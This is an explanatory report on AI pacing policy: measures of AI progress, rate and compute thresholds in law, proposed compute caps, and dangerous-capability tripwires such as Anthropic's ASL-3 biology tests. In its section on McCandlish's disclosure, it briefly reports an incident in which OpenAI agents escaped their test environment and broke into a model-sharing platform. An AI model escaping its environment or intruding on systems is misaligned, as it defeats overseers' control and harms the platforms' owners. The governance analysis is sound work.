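# What observable rates of AI progress should warrant slowing down

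## Measuring the speed of AI progress, and what slowing down could mean

The speed of AI progress is the rate at which AI systems gain capability. Since 2023, AI companies, legislators and researchers have tried to state in advance how capable AI may become, or how fast it may improve, before its developers should slow down. By 2026, deliberate slowing was usually called *pacing*. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses the term for any intervention that delays the arrival of AI of a given capability, with a full pause as the extreme case. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies (the ones building the most capable models) signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

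Anyone who wants to slow down AI development if progress gets too fast has to choose what to measure and what value counts as too fast, and both choices are harder than they look.

### Level and rate

Thresholds for AI come in two kinds, like heat detectors in buildings. A level threshold is a trigger at a fixed amount of capability or compute, regardless of how fast AI reached it. It works like a fixed-temperature detector, which goes off at about 58 °C. A rate threshold is a trigger at a speed of improvement, usually defined as a multiple of the speed in some earlier period, the baseline. It works like a rate-of-rise detector, which goes off when the temperature climbs by roughly 7 or 8 °C in a minute, even if the room is still cool.

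Rate and level thresholds for AI also share the weaknesses of the corresponding heat detectors. A rate-of-rise detector may never respond to a slow fire, and a burst of heat from an oven door can set it off when there is no fire. Similarly, AI could gradually reach a dangerous capability without crossing a rate threshold, and a one-off jump from a new training method could cross one even though no lasting acceleration had begun. A fixed-temperature detector responds late to a fast fire because its sensor takes time to warm up, and a level threshold may likewise give its warning when little time remains.

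The comparison fails in one respect. Everyone agrees on what a degree is, and nobody has an agreed unit of AI capability.

### Five measures of progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers know the figure from their own records, but outsiders can only estimate it. Training compute is an input, and better models do not always use more of it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training (the later stages of training) with a smaller model. The drop contributed to headlines about the death of scaling, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* casts some doubt on them.

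Effective compute corrects for this by counting better methods as if they were more compute. If a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles for the same FLOP. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, a 2025 run matched a 2019 run that used about 44 times as much compute. Other measures give very different results. The evaluation group METR cites a gain of 700 times since GPT-2, by some measures, in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Outsiders mostly have to guess the adjustment for a frontier model, because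 it depends on methods that companies keep secret.

Time horizon converts test results into human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined the 50% version as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR, where they did the work, times skilled professionals on a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the chance of success:

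$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a human, $\beta$ is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives exactly one half. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an AI can complete. People often misread it as how long an AI can work by itself, but models usually finish such tasks several times faster than humans do. METR publishes its analysis code and results for public models, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR does not measure some releases and that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

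A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, passed through an S-shaped curve like the one above. It then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later, after resetting the scale, at 150, so a model with twice the ECI of another is not twice as capable in any meaningful sense. Anyone can look up the ECI of a released model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps an internal version called AECI, which outsiders cannot recompute for models it has not released.

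Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, which has completed only the first and largest stage of training, predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and researchers also report it as log-perplexity. It is appealing because it is a single number that doesn't require anyone to design a benchmark. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to adopt it as a common measure, and he published OpenAI's internal figures to start the process. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), followed with Anthropic's curve. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data, and that loss does not depend at all on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

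Because of that omission, one of the five measures can show no progress between two models while another shows a clear gain. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

### Why "twice as fast" depends on the scale

Even with one measure and perfect data, people can disagree about whether progress sped up. Suppose the longest task that AI can handle doubles every six months:

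| Month | Task length | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | | |
| 6 | 2 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 hours | 2 | 1 |
| 18 | 8 hours | 4 | 1 |

Plotted in hours, the four points curve upwards, and progress in the last six months was four times as fast as in the first six. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, they lie on a straight line and show no acceleration. Conversely, task lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours show steady progress in hours but slowing progress in doublings.

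In general, let $x(t)$ be the measurement at time $t$ and let $g$ be the scale someone plots it on. The slope on that scale is $g'(x)\,x'(t)$, so the ratio of a later slope to an earlier one is

$$\frac{g'(x_2)}{g'(x_1)}\cdot\frac{x'(t_2)}{x'(t_1)}$$

The first factor comes entirely from the choice of scale, and the second comes from the data. Switching from hours to minutes makes no difference, because $g'$ is the same everywhere. But if we switch from hours to logarithms, the first factor falls to 1/8 of its value between 1 hour and 8 hours, which exactly cancels the eightfold increase in the curve's steepness.

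Speed restated as "years of progress per year" still depends on how progress is counted, though less obviously. Suppose the next model in the table, six months later, reaches 32 hours. That 24-hour jump is two periods' progress in one if counted in doublings, but six if counted in hours at the most recent pace (4 hours per period). A threshold at "three times the normal speed" would be crossed only if progress were counted in hours.

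A ratio of slopes means little until someone justifies the scale, and there are two ways to do that. One is to choose a scale on which past progress was linear, so that a bend is evidence that something changed. METR does roughly this for time horizon. It found that an exponential fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. The other way is to show that equal steps on the scale replace equal amounts of labour or add equal amounts of danger. Nobody has shown this for time horizon, and METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. The first justification is enough for an alarm that prompts people to investigate, but a claim that the world is becoming dangerous twice as fast needs the second.

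Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Converting log-perplexity to perplexity would still give a ratio between six and seven, because the values span such a narrow range. But the ratio doesn't measure how much capability improves with a given drop in loss. "Seven times faster" understates the change in capability if later drops bring larger improvements than earlier ones did, and overstates it if they bring smaller ones.

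The baseline needs the same scrutiny, because the size of a speedup depends on it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began climbing the ECI about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's pace doubled relative to its own past, but the increase was much smaller relative to an industry frontier that had already sped up.

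Estimates of capability are also noisy. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of about three and a half doublings. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because their errors are correlated, but comparing two neighbouring models still cannot establish that the pace has doubled. The trend over many models and several years is much more reliable, but a rate threshold is meant to catch a recent change. Capability trends already lag, since, as METR notes, they show an acceleration only after someone has built a model that reflects it.

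### Why speed might matter apart from level

The main argument for watching speed is that many protective activities take a roughly fixed amount of calendar time. Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some way at a 64-hour time horizon, and a developer has promised to start strengthening its security at 16 hours. The developer then has two doublings to finish the work, which is a year at six months per doubling but only six months at three months per doubling. If the security work takes nine months, the 16-hour threshold leaves enough time at the slower pace but not at the faster one, so the level threshold has to be lower when progress is faster.

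Testing is one of these activities. METR estimates that the runs for a time-horizon measurement should take about a day in theory, but in practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check for cheating and broken tasks. Institutions are even slower. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) worries that a bill could take longer to pass than a model generation lasts, and that a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports. In Leicht's security example, defenders may still be dealing with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, when a freely downloadable equivalent appears.

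Oversight of the research itself may be the hardest to speed up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that AI's growing role in building its successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and that the public also needs time to deliberate. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment (making models reliably pursue what their developers intend). The "year or two" is a judgement with no measurement behind it. Amodei also thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the problems that matter now. On that view, the value of extra time depends on how capable AI already is, and a threshold based only on the rate of progress could trigger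 a slowdown too early for it to help much.

Others think the speed of progress doesn't matter in itself, only the gap between capability and safety. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* follows this logic in its 2023 proposal that developers keep protective measures ahead of their models' dangerous capabilities, and stop scaling when they cannot. Developers could then progress quickly if their safeguards improved faster, but even slow progress would be unacceptable without safeguards. Lifland and colleagues want a slowdown but partly agree. They describe pauses, compute limits and restrictions on the models that do research as imperfect proxies for lowering risk, and would ideally cap the risk directly, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

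*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the gap view with an economic model in which a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged, yet in the baseline case it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. But the model's regulator limits how late any capability may arrive, so the comparison is between no delay and a bounded one, and it provides little evidence about a long slowdown. The remaining 51 percent risk is also a weak argument for leaving the schedule unchanged.

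The two views are closer than they appear, because even if only the gap matters, speed still matters whenever safety cannot accelerate along with capability. More compute and AI assistance might speed up alignment research, but it is much less clear that they would speed up a legislature. The practical disagreement is therefore about which safeguards are the bottleneck. Leicht makes the related point that one can want strict safety rules without wanting slower progress, or want slower progress so that fewer rules are necessary.

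### What slowing down could mean

The mildest form of slowing down is delaying release. The public gets a model later, but the developer may keep using it internally, including to build the next one. Some proposals therefore restrict internal use. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a deployment lag as a rule that AI research may use only models at least a certain number of months old, and a freeze as a capability level above which no model may do such research. Lifland and colleagues suggest a lag of perhaps nine months.

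A developer can also hold a training run by not starting it or by stopping it short of some limit. Meanwhile, researchers keep finding better methods, which accumulate unused. Lifland calls this backlog a software overhang and warns that it could produce a sudden burst of progress when training resumes, or leak to competitors. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that almost every form of slowing has some version of this problem. They argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the time gained.

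Capping research compute is also meant to slow the discovery of new methods. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, let independent auditors check this, and then move compute from capability research to customers and safety work. In their worked example, the share for capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway phase of AI improving AI, by a year. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much tighter version, with at least 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research done in the open, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else.

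The remaining form of slowing down is gating, in which developers take the next step only after reaching a safety result. Pachocki proposes "common limits" that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One candidate milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Gating does not set a speed, so progress need not slow if the safety result comes quickly.

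These forms can be combined, and people who reject one often support another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, yet wants legislation with speed limits. Lifland distinguishes unconditional pacing, such as a fixed 10 percent cap on research compute, from conditional pacing, which starts only when some condition holds. Thresholds are a form of conditional pacing, so they depend on how well the condition is specified.

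### Five questions for any threshold

In 2023, METR proposed that developers specify their limits, protections, evaluations, responses and accountability. Thresholds on speed need a slightly different list, because the choice of scale and baseline can determine the result before anyone collects data.

1. What does it measure? For a rate threshold, a full answer includes the scale, the baseline and the length of time over which someone calculates the speed.
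2. Why this number? A factor of two might come from evidence about how fast safeguards can improve, or it might just be a round figure.
3. Who checks? The developer may be the only party with the data, as with pretraining loss, or outsiders may be able to repeat the measurement.
4. What follows when AI crosses it? The response could be anything from a published report to a halt in training, and it matters whether the developer can waive it.
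5. What observation would show that AI has *not* crossed it? Someone should be able to name, before the measurement, a result that would count as "not yet". If the measure is too noisy or the wording too loose for any result to count that way, the threshold gives no guidance on when to slow down.

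## Training-compute triggers in law

Training compute is the easiest measure for agreeing in advance on when a trigger has not yet been met, because a training run has either used more than a stated number of operations or it hasn't. The EU's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order and state laws in California and New York all set thresholds on the level of training compute, but none of them requires anyone to slow down.

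### Why regulators chose compute

Besides being hard to dispute, training compute is available early. Nobody can run a capability test without a trained model, but a developer can calculate the compute from the training plan. For a language model, the usual approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. In a LessWrong thread that backslashN (2026) began as *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters per token and trained on about 60 tokens for each parameter. That makes 27 trillion tokens and $7.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer can also count from the hardware side. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each completing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, would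 get through the same total in about 84 days.

The EU AI Act relies on providers knowing before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. Its recitals attribute this to the amount of planning and upfront allocation of compute that training takes.

People can still argue about which operations count. The EU recitals include the compute used to generate synthetic training data. California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that uses one model to generate much of the next model's training data could therefore get two quite different totals.

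### What the laws require instead of a slowdown

| Law | Trigger | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Enforceable since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| US executive order of October 2023 | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government |
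| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In effect since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |

Under the EU Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may contest the presumption. Providers of such models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million,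 according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The power to restrict access is the strongest attached to any of the four triggers. It could keep a model off the European market, but it doesn't limit how fast the developer trains the next one.

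President Biden's executive order was much weaker. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, how they protected the resulting models, and the results of their safety tests. A lower threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The hope is that this evidence will lead to better policies later. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If a company doubled its pace of releases, its only added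 obligation would be to publish twice as many model reports.

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Legislators considered going further. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act had a similar ban. Both bans would have restricted release without setting a pace for development.

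Nobody derived either threshold from a measurement of when models become dangerous. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP is, by outside estimates, about half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, the leading model when legislators were negotiating the Act. No model known in October 2023 had reached $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the executive order's threshold was meant for the next generation. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above $10^{25}$, and its estimate for xAI's Grok 4 was above $10^{26}$.

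### How a fixed threshold decays

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If the requirement starts at $C_0$ and falls by a factor $r$ each year, then after $t$ years it is

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^{\,t}}$$

Suppose some dangerous capability takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year. Two years later it takes $10^{26}/9$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A legal trigger of $10^{26}$ FLOP would then be nine times too high to catch the capability, even though nobody had changed the law or hidden anything. At this rate, the requirement would fall tenfold, from the American threshold to the European one, in about 2.1 years.

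How fast the requirement falls is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of text prediction halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Patel and Han's experiments, which found a 44-fold gain over six years, imply a slower decline.

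| Estimate | Fall per year | Needed after two years, starting from $10^{26}$ | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 times | $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 3.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | $3.0 \times 10^{25}$ | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.4 years |

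Both probably understate how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of practical ability is falling, because they largely leave out later stages of training such as reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) instead uses benchmark scores, with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its estimates of the efficiency gain are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Threefold a year is thus a reasonable round number for the example, and even the slow estimates imply that a fixed threshold becomes obsolete within a few years.

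The price of getting a task done can fall much faster than the training compute needed for a given capability, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper, companies serve models more efficiently, and competition cuts margins. The two can even move in opposite directions. If a developer trains a smaller model on far more text than would be efficient, reaching a given capability takes more training compute, but every answer is cheaper. Updating a compute threshold based on falling prices would probably lower it too quickly.

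### What McCandlish disclosed

For most of this period, the decay was inferred from public models and small experiments. Direct evidence from a frontier developer came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, many of them considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, adds his explanation that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms as well as more compute. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification on X that backslashN cites.

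According to a note on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a $10^{26}$ FLOP model but expected future models to be much bigger. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were still below that threshold.

"Most" allows for important exceptions. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable model families, having used more than $10^{26}$, and guesses that Opus 5.5 did too. McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, and no outsider has audited the claim. It is still hard to dismiss, because Anthropic has the records and, as McCandlish acknowledged, disclosing this hurts Anthropic competitively.

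Some of SB 53's provisions apply to a developer as a whole, and others apply only to particular models. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above $10^{26}$ FLOP. If Fable is above the line, Anthropic is still covered and must publish a framework. But the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model, and the definition of a reportable loss of control, apply only to models above the line. Much of what Anthropic released in 2026 would fall outside both. The EU's lower trigger probably still covers many of these models, though outsiders cannot tell how many without compute figures for each one.

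McCandlish also argued that reliance on the $10^{26}$ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. The incident may be weaker evidence against compute triggers than it sounds, because the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If this definition was the obstacle, a lower compute threshold would not have made the break-in reportable, and the legislature would need to change the definition.

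The threshold is likely to become less useful. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above $10^{26}$ FLOP, even if it put no limits on its internal research, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish expects that AI systems will take over more of the research on algorithms and that progress could accelerate without much larger training runs. A regulator who tracked only the size of training runs might then miss the acceleration, and the threshold would lose usefulness fastest while progress was speeding up. If the annual efficiency gain rose from threefold to ninefold, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in 13 months instead of 25.

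### Lowering the number, or using it as a first filter

The obvious response is to update the threshold, which existing laws allow to differing degrees. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new act of parliament, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons to do so. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP for large developers since June 2026, IT之家 reports. McCandlish thinks this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, although it cannot see their figures. The proposal is therefore probably not an attempt to escape regulation, but the disclosure supporting it also advertises Anthropic's efficiency.

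If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about two years of that decline. A threshold low enough to cover an efficient model from 2028 would also cover many older, weaker models that raise little concern. GPT-4, released in 2023, was already trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP by outside estimates. A revenue requirement like California's spares small companies most of the burden, but it would also exempt a small company with a very efficient and dangerous model.

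Other defenders see compute as an initial filter rather than a precise measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use it to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, and should decide on safeguards by other means. This is a good answer to the complaint that large models are sometimes harmless, since a company can show that in the second stage. It's a much weaker answer to McCandlish's disclosure, because models the filter misses don't get that scrutiny. The EU Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. But if regulators need those grounds to find the dangerous models, the compute threshold is of little help.

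Another reply is that the most dangerous capabilities may always need more compute than frontier models used a year or two earlier. In Nesov's rough version of this argument, if the first Fable 5 model took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and methods discovered since then give a threefold gain, a developer would still need $10^{26}$ FLOP to match it and more to match Fable 5.2. The inputs are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. A compute trigger fails for a particular capability only when the compute it needs falls below the threshold, and the public doesn't know how much compute the capabilities that matter most need.

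### Proposals that would restrain development

A law can also restrict compute itself, rather than use it to identify which models to inspect. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computation used to train AI, to keep it from becoming too powerful, and to operate it, to keep it from running too quickly. Governments would enforce the caps through law and through security features in AI chips, similar to those in modern phones. Aguirre considers this feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. The caps are meant to prevent autonomous, general AI that matches or exceeds top human ability, so slower development would be a side effect.

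A fixed cap on training compute becomes less effective over time, as a fixed trigger does. A cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP would have permitted most of the Claude models of 2026, and better methods would let developers build more capable models under it every year. Progress would continue, though probably more slowly than without a cap, because one source of improvement would be gone.

Enforcement also gets harder. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second per chip, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes 10,000 chips about 290 days. After two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, the same chips could reach the same capability in 32 days. backslashN therefore calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A, one proposal for such an agreement, would make algorithmic discoveries public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster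 large enough to exploit them. Another commenter in the thread concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

Limits on research compute avoid part of this problem because they count more than the final training run. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of compute that goes to capability research, which would cover all of these uses. Each company would log every workload by chip type, hours and purpose, convert the hours to a common unit, and classify the work. It would then publish the audited totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities. Companies could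 start by putting these disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks.

The hard part is deciding which activities count as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything an AI company does would be perfectly robust, but they reject this rule because it would leave no room for safety research or serving customers. Their narrower definition deliberately errs towards counting too much. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic auditing method would fail against a company determined to cheat, for example by mislabelling projects or using outside compute, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

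A cap on the *share* of compute that a company spends on capability research loosens as the company buys more chips, though better algorithms don't make it outdated in the way they do a FLOP threshold. Suppose a company cuts capability research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute, and its total compute doubles every year. After about 2.1 years, it is doing as much capability research as before the cut, with better methods. Larsen and Dean hope the cap would give a year of delay. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

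Of the bills in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a legal limit on the pace of AI development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft on December 2 (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the first bill to address pacing directly. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

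The draft language lets CAISI limit either capability growth or inputs, but sets no number. A limit on capability growth would be a rate threshold, while a limit on inputs could look much like the cap that Larsen and Dean propose. To limit capability growth, CAISI would have to choose a scale and a baseline, both of which are difficult to choose, and companies would have an incentive to argue for the scale on which their progress looked slowest. Inputs are easier to audit, but the regulator would have to keep tightening the limit as methods improved.

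The draft has stronger enforcement powers than the state laws. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The draft also includes civil penalties for violations, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which describes the proposal as a floor that states could build on. Neither of the two rival bills includes a speed limit. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before the release of an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

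None of the three is law. Hashim and colleagues consider time the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall about fivefold in those 18 months.

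## Dangerous-capability tests as tripwires

Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, so developers also test models directly for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A test becomes a tripwire when the developer commits in advance to a stated response to a particular result. Most tripwires are set at a level of ability rather than a rate of progress, but the rate still matters because a model that improves fast enough can go from harmless to dangerous between two tests.

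### The if-then commitment

The promise behind a tripwire is often called an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a set threshold on a test, the developer must have a specified safeguard in place or halt.

In its 2023 proposal, METR, then named ARC Evals, gave the example of a model that could walk an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent users from getting that help before deploying the model, even internally. It would also need security strong enough to keep thieves from taking the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Without that security, it should not develop further models with the same ability.

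METR's main argument for these commitments is that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on one. Someone who expects a catastrophe gets a halt if the warning signs appear, and a sceptic gives up little if they don't. But this works only if the tests are accurate, and METR was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably gave early warning without constant false alarms. It also suggested an exception that removes the halt when competition is fiercest. A developer could keep scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably risky and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, as long as it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

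Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. If a model tripped an ASL-3 test before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. Training would stay paused if the model was close to having the dangerous capabilities, but if the test was too sensitive, Anthropic would write a new one and resume training.

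A warning test should err on the side of going off early, so there must be a way to correct one that is too sensitive. Allowing corrections also creates an obvious loophole, because the company that wants to resume training decides whether the test was too strict. Changes to Anthropic's policy at least required its board's approval.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic deployed with ASL-3 safeguards. The relevant threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

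No single test can establish what counts as significant help, so Anthropic used several proxies, most of them about biology. A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is below the threshold, and a rule-in test is meant to show that the model has crossed it. Some tests had one cutoff for ruling out and another for ruling in, and results between the two were inconclusive.

| Test | Result that would reassure | Result that would alarm | Claude Opus 4 |
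|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | At most 2.8 times the control group's score | At least 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Long tasks, first set | Below 50% | Above 80% | 83% |
| Long tasks, second set | Below 50% | Above 80% | 72% |
| Specialist multiple-choice questions | Below the expert average of 22.1% | No separate line | Above the expert average |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and another group could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Outside graders gave the control group an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, though every participant made critical errors.

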